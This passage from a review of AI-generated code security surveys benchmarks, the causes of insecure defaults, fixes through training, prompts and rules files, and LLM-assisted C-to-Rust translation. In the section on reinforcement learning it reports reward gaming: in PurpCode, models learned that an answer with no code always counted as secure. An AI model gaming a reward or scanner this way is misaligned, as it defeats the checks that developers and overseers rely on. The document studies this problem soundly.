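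Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, tested complete web applications by attacking them. They had Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) build the same application, which had user accounts, file uploads, a search page and an administrator's area. Each agent built it three times with the Python framework FastAPI and three times with the JavaScript framework Next.js, for a total of 12 applications.

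Ong and Vikati then ran 33 automated tests on each application, such as requesting somebody's data without logging in. Twenty-five tests checked behaviour that the prompts had asked for, and the other eight checked protections that they had not asked for.

| Tests passed | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Requested behaviour, FastAPI | 96% | 92% |
| Requested behaviour, Next.js | 73% | 75% |
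| Unrequested protections, both frameworks | 42% | 40% |

The high scores in the first row mostly measure how well the agents followed instructions. For instance, the prompt told them to accept only CSV and JSON files, so they had to reject program files to comply. Only the bottom row measures what happens when nobody asks for security.

Both agents always provided three of the eight unrequested protections. They blocked path traversal, handled negative page numbers, and avoided revealing which email addresses had accounts. They never limited repeated login attempts or added any of three security headers, which are instructions that tell a browser to block certain attacks. They rejected the password "a" in 3 of the 12 applications. The 40 per cent rate depends a good deal on Ong and Vikati's decision to count each header separately. If the three headers had been one test, both agents would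 have scored above 50 per cent.

The missing limit on login attempts lets an attacker guess passwords as fast as the server can respond. This weakness differs from the joined query because the agent left out a protection that the prompt didn't mention, rather than repeating a bad pattern. People who write small web applications often omit this limit too.

The framework made more difference to security than the agent did. FastAPI and the tools that come with it handle much of the checking of uploads and other input, and Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap between the frameworks to such protections. In Next.js the agents had to write more of these checks themselves, with mixed results. Claude Code's upload page accepted `.exe` files in two of its three attempts, and its overall score ranged from 60 to 92 per cent.

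A model's choice of framework can therefore affect security even if both frameworks use memory-safe languages. In the tests by Twist and colleagues, older models chose Flask for most Python web servers, apparently because they had seen it more often. Whether this preference makes applications less secure depends on which checks Flask leaves to the model. Framework maintainers can also make new applications safer without any change to the model.

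The agents' password handling shows no sign of outdated, insecure practices. A secure application stores a scrambled version of each password, made by a function slow enough to hinder guessing. Claude Code always used bcrypt, and Codex used PBKDF2 or scrypt. A security reviewer could approve any of the three, but Codex seems to have lost a point on FastAPI for its choice, so the four-point difference between the agents on that framework means very little.

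However, in two of its six applications, Codex wrote its own code for login tokens, the signed pieces of text that prove who a user is. One version didn't check the signing method named in a token, a check that guards against a known type of forgery. Ong and Vikati see this mainly as extra code to review.

Twelve applications are too few to estimate rates precisely, and the two frameworks don't represent all web development. The prompts were also cumulative, so a mistake in the login system could cause later tests to fail.

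Two other studies of whole applications used much larger samples. *AI generated code found to produce predictable weaknesses* (Bushell-Embling, 2026) reports that the security company Secure Code Warrior evaluated 1,760 codebases from 16 models and found an average of 15 confirmed vulnerabilities per codebase, 4.3 of them severe. The most common was writing sensitive information to log files. In an older study cited in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), researchers found exploitable vulnerabilities in at least 11 per cent of 2,500 PHP websites generated by GPT-4. These results don't show that code has become less secure since GPT-4, because Secure Code Warrior counted many types of weakness, whereas the PHP figure covers only websites with a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

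### Why the rates differ

Much of the difference comes from what each study counts, so the same model can look secure in one study and insecure in another. Suppose a model writes an application with 200 functions, of which 10 involve a choice between a secure and an insecure method. If the model makes the secure choice 62 per cent of the time, about four functions will have a flaw. A researcher could truthfully report that 98 per cent of the functions are free of these flaws, that the model passes 62 per cent of security tests, or that fewer than 1 per cent of such applications have none of these flaws (0.62 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.008).

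The number of flaws found also depends on the method used to find them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* gives an example from SecurityEval, a benchmark whose creators used it to test code from Copilot. The static analysis tool CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18 per cent of samples, while people who read the code found it in 74 per cent. Static tools look for known patterns and miss insecure code that doesn't match one. Ong and Vikati ran five such tools on their 12 applications and found nothing, although the attacks had exposed several weaknesses. A missing limit on login attempts, for example, leaves no suspicious line for a tool to find.

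Static analysis can also flag harmless code. In Veracode's test, the tool checks a single function, but in a real program another function might already have removed dangerous characters from the input. Some of the code that fails for XSS or log injection might therefore be safe in context. Veracode's results could be too high or too low, and repeating the test with actual attacks would help to settle which.

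Researchers also disagree about whether insecure code and broken code should count as the same failure. A function that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so a model could get a perfect security score by writing only such functions. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* avoids this by using CWEval, a benchmark that tests separately whether code works and whether it resists attack. Each task comes with two reference solutions, one that works but is insecure and one that passes both sets of tests. This guarantees that a secure solution exists and that the security tests reject the insecure one.

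Veracode checks syntax and security but not whether the function works. This probably affects its results less than it once did, because recent models rarely fail at short functions. SusVibes and SecureVibeBench also count broken code as a failure, which lowers the score of an agent that writes few insecure solutions but struggles with large projects.

Comparing scores from different tests reveals little about whether security is improving, so repeated results from the same test are better evidence. The Veracode series and SusVibes both suggest some improvement during 2026, though Veracode changed its set of models and SusVibes compares different agents.

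### The lack of a fair human baseline

None of these tests had programmers do the same tasks under the same conditions, so the results don't show whether models write less secure code than people. Veracode concedes that even people struggle to trace data through a program consistently, so programmers would probably miss some of the XSS and log injection flaws too.

The available comparisons are weak. *VibeGuard* cites a finding by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, that AI-generated code had 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. That figure covers problems of every kind, and the AI code may have been written for different kinds of work. *VibeGuard* also mentions a Georgia Tech project that had traced 74 published vulnerabilities to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026. Nobody can turn this count into a rate without knowing how much code those tools wrote.

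In a Checkmarx survey of 2,350 security managers and developers, organisations whose code was 81 to 100 per cent AI-generated shipped vulnerable code at 3.4 times the rate of those with 1 to 20 per cent. But a company that lets AI write nearly all its code may also be young, short of staff or careless about review, and any of these could explain the difference.

SusVibes doesn't allow a fair comparison between agents and people, because Zhao and colleagues selected only features that people had at some point written with a vulnerability. An agent that avoids the flaw in a third of its working solutions therefore scores better than those people did. A benchmark made only of tasks that a model had failed would be unfair to the model in the same way.

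The missing baseline matters for lock-in because the worked model of the training loop compares a language model's defaults with the choices people would make by themselves. If language models write 16 per cent of database queries insecurely, using their defaults makes new code safer than if people wrote 30 per cent that way, but less safe than if people wrote only 5 per cent that way.

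## What causes the insecure defaults and what changes them

Veracode's spring 2026 update offers two explanations for why models write insecure code. They might copy insecure patterns that were common in their training data, or they might fail to work out where a piece of data came from and so miss that an attacker could control it. If models copy, old code sets the default and the training loop can keep it going. If they lose track of where data came from, cleaning up the corpus would do little, and a model that reasons better might stop making the mistake even with the same corpus.

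### What each explanation predicts

Models pass about 84 per cent of the SQL injection tasks in Veracode's own test, which conflicts with Veracode's version of the copying explanation. Veracode says models build database queries by joining strings because their training data contains thousands of queries written that way and far fewer parameterised ones. If that were right, models should fail most of these tasks.

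Copying could still explain this if most queries in the training data are parameterised. With the worked model's function *f*, a pass rate of 84 per cent requires a corpus that is 84 per cent secure if *k* is 1, or 63 per cent secure if *k* is 3. Veracode gives no count, so the corpus could be that secure. Models also learn from writing about code, and Veracode notes in the same article that the joined query is flagged as insecure countless times in the models' training data.

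The data-flow explanation accounts for the SQL injection results without extra assumptions. A programmer who parameterises every query doesn't need to know which values came from users, so a model can write safe queries out of habit. Veracode argues that XSS and log injection are different because the model has to follow the user's input through several functions to the page or the log. If so, models should do badly at both, and on average they do, with pass rates of 18 per cent for XSS and 13 per cent for log injection.

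But both flaws often have a fix as simple as the parameterised query. A model could write `textContent` instead of `innerHTML`, or use `%r` for every value it logs in Python, without tracing where the data came from. Vonk writes that log injection has no safe function to call, but this overlooks options like `%r`. Presumably few programmers use them, in which case models that copy programmers' code would also have a low pass rate for log injection.

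XSS is more useful for choosing between the explanations because its results have begun to change, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 60 per cent. Vonk attributes the change to modern frameworks that escape text by default, so a model trained on enough recent code picks the safe form more often. He also cites Chris Wysopal of Veracode, who told TechTarget that the gains don't yet prove that models can track which inputs come from users and where they go. If Vonk is right, models have learned a safer pattern for XSS from recent code, which has no such pattern for logging.

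Veracode found that many models did much worse in Java than in Python, even on SQL injection. Trouble with data flow shouldn't cause such a large gap, because the data flow in an SQL injection flaw is much the same in both languages. Veracode suspects that the models learned from millions of lines of Java that predate modern security frameworks. The gap is the best evidence in the Veracode series that models copy insecure code from their training data, although the company's scanner might also be stricter with Java.

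### Flaws that come from unstated rules

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested a wider range of flaws, and some of their results fit neither explanation. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and had six agents write it again from a description that doesn't mention security. Each vulnerability appears three times, as a missing function, a missing file and a missing section of the project, which makes 450 tasks. Hidden tests check whether the new code works and whether it withstands attack. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure code in 25 per cent of tasks.

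| Type of flaw | Working and secure, average of six agents |
|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34% |
| Files and paths | 24% |
| Injection | 24% |
| Deserialisation (rebuilding objects from stored data) | 19% |
| Access control | 18% |
| Input validation | 15% |
| Server-side request forgery | 2% |
| Information exposure | 1% |

Server-side request forgery means that an attacker gets a server to fetch an address the attacker chose, such as one inside the company's own network. Preventing it requires a rule about which addresses the server may contact, and preventing information exposure requires a rule about which data to withhold. The task descriptions don't give these rules, and the agents almost never supplied them. By contrast, checking that an index lies within an array is part of writing good code, and an agent can do it without knowing what the application is for.

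Copying doesn't explain the bottom two rows well, because the right rule differs between applications. Tracing a user's input wouldn't help much with information exposure, since the leaked data usually belong to the application. These two rows cover only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities, but all six agents did badly on both.

### Evidence of copying

Researchers suspected early on that models were copying insecure code from their training data. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues (2021) considered it certain that Copilot had learned from exploitable code, given how much unvetted code it had processed. Two later studies tested for copying using mistakes with a known history.

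In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) took 153 vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects, cut each file off just before the vulnerable lines, and let Copilot continue. It wrote the original vulnerability in 51 cases (33 per cent), the programmers' later fix in 39 (25 per cent), and something else in 63.

Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers, but their sample can't support this because they chose only places where a human had made the mistake, the same problem as with *SusVibes*. The results are more informative about copying. Copilot wrote the fix in 16 per cent of the cases from 2017, 26 per cent of those from 2018 and 41 per cent of those from 2019. In the abstract, they describe this as a greater tendency to write vulnerable code for older cases, but the share of cases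 in which Copilot wrote vulnerable code stayed between 31 and 34 per cent. Only 32 cases date from 2019, and they found no definitive evidence that Copilot was reciting its training data.

Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, ran a similar test with 16,899 one-statement bugs in Java projects. Most of the bugs were not security flaws. The largest version of Codex, the model behind Copilot, wrote the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times.

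This ratio covers only places where a person had already made a mistake, so it doesn't mean that Codex wrote twice as much buggy code as correct code in general. The buggy line was probably a natural thing to write in those places. Codex gave bugs and fixes about the same probability, which fits this explanation. Developers had fixed all of the bugs by early 2019, before anyone collected the training data, so Codex must have learned the mistakes from leftover copies or produced them on its own.

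Adding a one-line comment above the gap brought the ratio down to 1.03, but the software that wrote those comments had access to the corrected code, so they may have revealed the fix. Comments written from the buggy code instead gave Codex a ratio of 1.56, which is still an improvement, but they made the other models worse.

Those systems are long obsolete, but current models copy too. Five security experts working with Wu, Ge and colleagues read 20 failed attempts by each agent. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's published code from memory, along with the vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more than any other agent. This kind of copying depends less on how common a practice is, because one famous flawed file could be enough to cause it.

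Existing code also seems to prompt copying. The agents' code was at least as secure when they rebuilt a whole section of a project as when they filled in a single function, although the whole section was harder to get working. Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function leads the agent to reproduce what was there before.

### Filtering the corpus

Removing insecure examples from the corpus, or giving secure ones more weight, would test the copying explanation more directly. Asare and colleagues proposed adding secure examples for the types of flaw where Copilot did badly, but they didn't try it.

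The worked model suggests that, when amplification is strong, a somewhat better filter can change the output from mostly insecure to mostly secure. Suppose that 70 per cent of the examples of some choice are insecure and *k* = 3, so that 93 per cent of the language model's output is insecure. If a company deletes half of the insecure examples, 54 per cent of the remaining examples and 61 per cent of the output are insecure. If it deletes three-quarters of them, those shares fall to 37 and 17 per cent.

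But somebody has to find the insecure examples first. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained a model to detect vulnerable code. On four benchmarks it caught 81 per cent of the vulnerable samples on average, but only 59 per cent of the samples it flagged were vulnerable, even though it was given the type of flaw to look for. A company that filtered its corpus this way would throw out a lot of good code, and even more if vulnerable code were rarer in the corpus than in the benchmarks. Asare and colleagues add that code that looks secure today may later turn out to be vulnerable.

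### Training models to write secure code

Post-training aims to make a model write safer code without removing the insecure examples from its training data. Wu, Du and colleagues compared three methods on small open models. SafeCoder fine-tunes a model on selected security fixes from GitHub. ProSec trains it on pairs of vulnerable and corrected code to favor the corrected version. The researchers' own method, SecCoderX, uses reinforcement learning, which scores the code a model writes and makes high-scoring code more likely.

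The detector described above supplies the security part of the score. A secure answer gets 2 points and an insecure one gets 0. Another part compares the answer's length with what the model wrote before training, giving 1 point for a similar length and −2 for a drastic cut. There is also a point for correct formatting. The total is

```
format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)
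```

where similarity, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the structure of the code matches the earlier answer. A secure answer of the usual length with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6, or 7.6. Repeating the old insecure answer scores 2. An empty answer may count as secure, but it scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 4, or −3. The best way to score well is therefore to make a small repair.

*PurpCode* (2025) also used reinforcement learning, with code analysers providing the reward, and found that models learned that an answer with no code always counted as secure. It therefore gave full reward only to answers that contained code, and 0.8 to refusals.

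These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on two benchmarks:

| Training | CyberSecEval: secure | CyberSecEval: how well it works | CyberSecEval: combined | CWEval: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 54.3 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| ProSec | 69.3 | 25.7 | 16.1 | 25.0 |
| SafeCoder | 67.9 | 39.4 | 24.3 | 16.0 |
| SecCoderX | 69.4 | 56.5 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

The combined score weights each secure answer by how well it works. All three methods made the model's code more secure on CyberSecEval, but ProSec and SafeCoder broke so much of it that the combined score fell. They also cut the model's HumanEval+ score from 80 to around 60, while SecCoderX raised the HumanEval+ score slightly.

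Wu, Du and colleagues report that SecCoderX improves the combined score by about 10 per cent in relative terms, or between 2.0 and 3.5 points averaged over both benchmarks, depending on the model. On CyberSecEval, another AI model judged how well the code worked. On CWEval, which uses real tests, one of the three models gained 1.4 points, equivalent to fewer than two of the 119 tasks, and another did slightly worse than before. The researchers were testing their own method against its rivals, so somebody else needs to repeat the comparison.

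They conclude that secure coding knowledge is already present in the models and that the right reward is enough to bring it out. The results support this only weakly, since the trained models still wrote a lot of insecure code. Models this small may lack some of the knowledge, or the detector may be too unreliable for training.

Tests and static analysis can supply the reward instead. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali, 2026) combined them in a small pilot and gave partial credit for programs that at least ran. The scanner found nothing wrong with any of the code before or after the reinforcement learning, so the pilot couldn't have shown a security gain. Only 5 per cent of the resulting programs passed even one test.

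### Asking for secure code

A prompt changes neither the corpus nor the model, so if a short instruction removes a flaw, the model must already have been able to write the secure form but did not do so by default. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) describes an early study in which ChatGPT could recognise vulnerabilities in its code but kept writing them.

Wu, Ge and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the agents, adding one sentence that asked for code "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The last column below is calculated from their pass rates.

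| Model | Working and secure, before → after | Share of working code that was vulnerable, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% → 46.2% | 72% → 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% → 38.2% | 76% → 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% → 37.6% | 75% → 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% → 19.1% | 76% → 73% |

For three of the four models, this is a large effect for a one-sentence reminder, and the code worked almost as often as before. Those three reached about 50 per cent on deserialisation, file handling and memory safety, so they could avoid many of these flaws but hadn't done so without the reminder. Server-side request forgery and information exposure stayed near the bottom, which makes sense if avoiding them requires a rule that the reminder doesn't contain.

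Other experiments found much smaller effects. A similar reminder added only 1 to 8 points on *SusVibes*, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 tasks each with and without security instructions. With the instructions, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent, an average of two fewer per model. Llama 3.3 got slightly worse. Memory allocation flaws hardly changed, although the instructions mentioned integer overflow, a common cause of them.

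Naming the flaw in the prompt doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *SecureForge* (2026) tested a general request for secure code and one that also described the weakness under test. Neither reduced flaws as much as prompts that its own software had optimised for the purpose.

Newer models may respond better to security reminders. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, notes that on BaxBench, a benchmark of web application back ends, a general reminder helped reasoning models but not others. But age can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.5, one of the agents in the *SusVibes* tests, is only one release older than GPT-5.6 Sol. Wu, Ge and colleagues ran every model at its highest reasoning setting and used stronger wording, and either could have made a difference.

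### Rules files and lists of requirements

A rules file is a text file in a project that a coding agent reads before it starts work. A team can put its security requirements there once instead of repeating them in every request. Andročec recommends this, though in his experiment he put the text directly in the prompt. An agent receives the same words either way, so the effect is probably similar.

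He wrote descriptions of 100 web applications and had Claude Code and Codex build each one twice, once from the description alone and once with an extra paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph lists specific measures, such as parameterised queries, strong password hashing and secure cookies. Scanners then checked all 400 applications.

The paragraph reduced the number of findings per application by about a third with both agents, from roughly 20 to between 13 and 14. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Most of the overall reduction came from fewer missing security headers, cookie settings and similar defaults. Andročec didn't check whether an attacker could exploit any of the findings. Even so, the reduction shows that the agents could add these protections but had left them out without the paragraph.

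As a side effect, the security paragraph doubled the number of packages that an application directly depended on, from about 3 to more than 6. Published warnings about serious flaws in those packages and their dependencies rose from 198 to 344. Some of the additions were pointless. In 38 pairs of Node.js applications whose descriptions didn't mention users or accounts, Andročec found that 17 applications included a login or session package without the security paragraph and 36 did with it. Claude Code also took nearly twice as long per application.

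The extra warnings came mostly from the agents' choice of package. To hash passwords, for example, an agent could install `bcrypt`, which at the time brought in build tools with known flaws, or `bcryptjs`, which didn't. Of the Node.js applications built with the security paragraph, 67 used at least one package like `bcrypt` and averaged 5.1 serious warnings. Another 12 used only packages like `bcryptjs` and had none. Andročec noticed this pattern after the fact, and 11 of the 12 applications came from Claude Code, so the pattern needs a proper test. It suggests that a rules file should name the package as well as the protection.

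Security requirements can also stop code from working. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) supplied such requirements for 28 BaxBench tasks. The share of working solutions that resisted every attack rose from 65 to 86 per cent, but the number of these solutions rose only from 17 to 18, which implies that the total number of working solutions fell from 26 to 21. When an agent wrote the code, it produced slightly fewer secure, working solutions with the requirements than without them in both frameworks tested.

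With so few tasks, none of these differences in secure, working solutions is statistically significant. The fall in working solutions still matters, because someone who looked only at working code would see a big security gain and miss that fewer solutions worked.

### Reasoning and feedback

Most recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to detect a flaw. According to MSP Channel's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models passed at least 70 per cent of Veracode's tasks, while GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason, passed 52 per cent. OpenAI may also have trained the two kinds differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. The gap is smaller across many companies' models. Trent (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*, gives Veracode's 2026 averages as 56 per cent for reasoning models and 51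 per cent for the rest.

Taking more steps doesn't automatically make an agent's code more secure. In tests by Wu, Ge and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 wrote the most secure code in the fewest steps, while three other agents took about twice as many. Within each model, secure solutions mostly took no longer than vulnerable ones.

Feedback can leave code insecure when none of it concerns an attack, as happened in one attempt by the Chinese model Kimi K3. Kimi had to read YAML files in a Java application, and it used a library's default settings, which carry the same kind of danger as PyYAML's old `yaml.load`. It then wrote its own tests, found and fixed a problem with corrupt files, and ended up with 33 checks, but none of this feedback concerned an attack. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe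 option.

Running a static analysis tool while the agent works could provide that kind of feedback for flaws the tool recognises. Researchers should then judge the result by other means, such as real attacks, because an agent that fixes whatever a scanner reports will do well on that scanner. Review by another model may catch other flaws. For 44 per cent of the tasks, at least one of the six agents found a secure, working solution, compared with 25 per cent for the best agent alone. A reviewer wouldn't close that whole gap, since it would have to recognise the flaw in code it didn't write.

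### How far prevalence explains the defaults

The one-sentence reminder removed about 36 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's working but vulnerable solutions, 25 per cent of GLM's, 19 per cent of Qwen's and 8 per cent of DeepSeek's. These figures are a rough measure of how many of the vulnerable solutions came from a model that could write the secure form but didn't do so by default.

Prevalence probably caused many of those defaults, but rewarding models for passing tests that never include an attack may have caused others. Some of the flaws that remained after the reminder may be habits too strong for one sentence to change, and others may reflect missing knowledge or unstated rules. Prevalence therefore seems to be an important cause where a simple secure alternative exists, as with database queries and YAML files, and a minor cause of the flaws at the bottom of the table.

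Even where prevalence causes insecure defaults, a company that trains models can do a lot to change them. Anthropic's best score on Veracode's test rose from 50 to 73 per cent in a year, and public code can't have changed nearly that much in that time. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn't a Uniformly Safer Model* similarly argues that many risky choices in Python are short and explicit, so a few stronger defaults could make a noticeable difference. A company could also add a security reminder to the instructions its agent receives before every task.

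Training can correct some insecure defaults more easily than others. A company can train its model to parameterise every query, whatever the application, but it can't decide in advance which hospital employees should see which patients' records, so the model has to ask the user or guess.

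## C and C++ code and the cost of moving to memory-safe languages

A model that extends a C program writes C to fit the existing code, whatever its training corpus contained. Better post-training can make the new C safer but can't make the program memory-safe. Whether the program stays in C depends mostly on the cost of switching, which AI could raise or lower.

### Why so much C and C++ remains

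Nobody has an exact count of the C and C++ code in use, though it certainly runs to billions of lines. Hurley (2024) cites a report by agencies from several countries that found memory-unsafe code in 52 per cent of 172 critical open-source projects. According to the Android Open Source Project's undated page *Memory unsafety*, C, C++ and assembly code makes up over 70 per cent of the Android platform and appears in about half of Play Store apps.

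Replacing this code by hand would be extremely expensive. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite one billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Wallach manages a translation programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Programmers have to work out what the old code does and which of its oddities other programs rely on, then test the replacement, so typing the new code can't account for much of the cost.

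Much of the difficulty of replacing C code comes from the other programs that depend on it. The file-transfer tool curl, for example, comes with a C library that hundreds of open-source applications use. A replacement has to accept the same calls and behave the same way, or all those applications have to change. David called this technical interrelatedness.

Having staff trained in C or C++ is probably a weaker reason for a company to stay with those languages, since Meyerovich and Rabkin found that programmers keep learning new ones. Certified tools are a stronger reason, because a company that makes software for cars or aircraft needs evidence that its compiler meets the industry's safety standard, and vendors have had decades to collect that evidence for C compilers. Wallach reports that several vendors now offer Rust tools qualified under ISO 26262, the standard for cars, but that in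 early 2026 qualification for avionics, rail and space was still only planned.

### How Android reduced its memory errors

According to Wallach, roughly 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Chrome and Windows exploit memory errors, which agrees with Microsoft's older figure. But these products are written largely in C and C++, and a web application in Python has a very different mix of flaws.

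Google has shown with Android that memory errors' share of vulnerabilities can fall a long way without rewriting most of the old code. From 2019 it focused on writing new Android code in memory-safe languages. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that memory errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities over six years. Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

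The number of memory errors also fell, so their share did not shrink only because other kinds of flaw became more common. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, so the number halved, on average, at least once about every two years and four months.

It fell this fast because a large part of each year's flaws comes from recently written code. Older code that is otherwise left alone gradually becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws. Google therefore gained much more from changing the language of new code than the proportion of Rust in Android would suggest. It didn't have to stop using C++, and its Android developers still added more C++ than they deleted in 2025, though by then they were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

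Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The Rust rate is based on a single flaw, but even at the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, which is five to six times higher, the C and C++ rate would be about 900 times as large. The greater uncertainty is how many flaws in the Rust code have not yet been found.

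The flaw was a buffer overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF, in one of the "unsafe" blocks that make up about 4 per cent of Android's Rust. Android's memory allocator, which places guard pages around large allocations, would have prevented an attacker from exploiting it.

Android is strong evidence against lock-in for projects that keep growing and can mix languages. Their developers can move away from C gradually by writing new code in a memory-safe language, without paying $1,000 a line to translate existing code. This helps much less with a finished library that receives few additions but still reads untrusted files. Someone has to translate, replace or keep patching that library.

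### Translating C into Rust

Translation starts with a first draft in Rust. Here is a C function that fetches an item from a list, followed by two ways of writing it in Rust:

```c
int get(int *items, int i) { return items[i]; }
```

```rust
// Close to the C, including its flaw
unsafe fn get_raw(items: *const i32, i: isize) -> i32 {
    *items.offset(i)
}

// Safe: a slice carries its own length
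fn get_safe(items: &[i32], i: usize) -> Option<i32> {
    items.get(i).copied()
}
```

If the list has ten items and the program tries to read an eleventh, the C function and `get_raw` both read whatever comes next in memory. `get_safe` returns `None` to show that the item doesn't exist. But the code that calls `get_safe` must supply a slice and handle a missing item, so it has to change too. Such changes can spread through a whole program, which makes safe translation much harder than replacing code line by line.

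Older translators such as c2rust follow fixed rules and produce code like `get_raw`. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes the output of such tools as unsafe, unidiomatic and highly verbose. A language model can write the safe version directly, but it may mistranslate the original.

Next, the compiler checks the draft, and the model uses any error messages to try again. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, argue that models often break Rust's rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of memory and for how long, and that repairing errors afterwards comes too late. Their system, TRAVEL, first searches for good chains of reasoning using a list of rules, such as replacing C's manual memory allocation with types that free their own memory. It then trains the model by reinforcement learning. A translation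 scores −1 if it doesn't compile or passes no tests. Otherwise, its score is the share of tests it passes. A second score rates the reasoning.

| Source of the C functions | Functions | Gain in compilation success | Fall in unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's industrial code | 100 | 18.3% | 13.1% |
| Linux kernel | 107 | 16.5% | 13.1% |

The fall in unsafe code is modest, perhaps partly because neither score directly penalises an "unsafe" block. A translation like `get_raw` could therefore earn full marks. The reduction presumably comes from the list of rules.

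The third job is to test whether the two programs behave alike. Luo and colleagues have another model generate five inputs for each function, then run the original C on them and compare its results with the translation's. Five inputs can easily miss a rare case. Differential fuzzing runs both programs on a much larger stream of generated inputs and flags any difference. Google's security team used it when replacing giflib, a C library that reads GIF images. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version ran as fast as the original but the AI translation still needed human oversight.

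Sometimes a translated program should behave differently from the original, though. Wallach gives the example of a C program that copies a password into an eight-byte buffer, where a long input overwrites the variable that records whether the password was right. Google's Gemini translated it into Rust without the overflow. A test with long passwords could show a difference between the two programs, but removing the overflow is the reason for translating. It takes a person, or at least a written specification, to tell which differences are repairs and which are mistakes. Many old programs have neither a specification nor a good set of tests.

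The last step is to remove the unsafe code that remains. In *LLM4C2Rust*, Bedell, Siavash and Moin (2026) did this with seven small command-line programs from GNU Coreutils, including `cat`, `head` and `tail`. Their system translates a program into unsafe Rust block by block, then has a model refine it using relevant passages from the Rust documentation. It also uses the compiler to check the model's report of what it made safe. Several of the programs ended up with no raw pointer dereferences (direct uses of a memory address, as in `get_raw`) and no unsafe type conversions. These programs may still contain unsafe lines, which the researchers count separately.

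The models in that experiment, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and o3-mini, are several generations old, so current ones would probably do better. Bedell and colleagues also cite an earlier method that reduced unsafe lines by only 24 per cent. The result is still far from normal practice, judging by Android's 4 per cent in code that developers wrote in Rust from the start.

Removing unsafe code can change what a program does. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AkiraRust* that repair tools often produce code that passes the safety checkers but doesn't do what the programmer intended. For instance, if a program reserves memory with one alignment and releases it with another, changing either one may satisfy the checker, but which change is right depends on what the code is for. Their own system repaired unsafe Rust with the intended behaviour about 92 per cent of the time. At that rate, if a program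 needed 50 independent repairs, the chance of getting them all right would be under 2 per cent. The tests that the system writes to catch wrong repairs missed about one in nine.

### The Ladybird port

The best-documented port of 2026 is that of Ladybird, a web browser written in C++ that a non-commercial project is building from scratch. Its developers had been looking for a memory-safe language for some time. In 2024 they rejected Rust because it was a poor fit for the browser's object-oriented design. They tried Swift instead, but it never worked well enough with C++ and had limited support outside Apple's systems. In February 2026 the project's founder announced that it would adopt Rust after all (Kling, 2026, *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*).

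Kling began with the front end of the JavaScript engine, the part that turns a script into bytecode (simple instructions that the engine runs). He chose it because it was fairly self-contained and had a very large set of tests. He guided Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts and made the main decisions himself, including what to port, in what order, and how the Rust should look. Afterwards he had different models search the new code for mistakes and bad patterns.

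Kling required the Rust version to produce the same output as the C++ version, byte for byte. This made testing much easier, since any difference counted as an error. The new code passed 52,898 tests from the official JavaScript suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own without a regression, and it was no slower. Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took about two weeks. He estimates that it would have taken him several months by hand.

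To match the old output, the Rust code copied the structure of the C++, down to the way it assigned registers (numbered slots for temporary values), and Kling admitted that it wasn't idiomatic Rust. Ladybird (2026) made the Rust version the default in February, and by the April newsletter the developers no longer had to match the C++. The copied method of assigning registers had been taking about 800 milliseconds while the browser loaded x.com, and they replaced it with a much simpler one.

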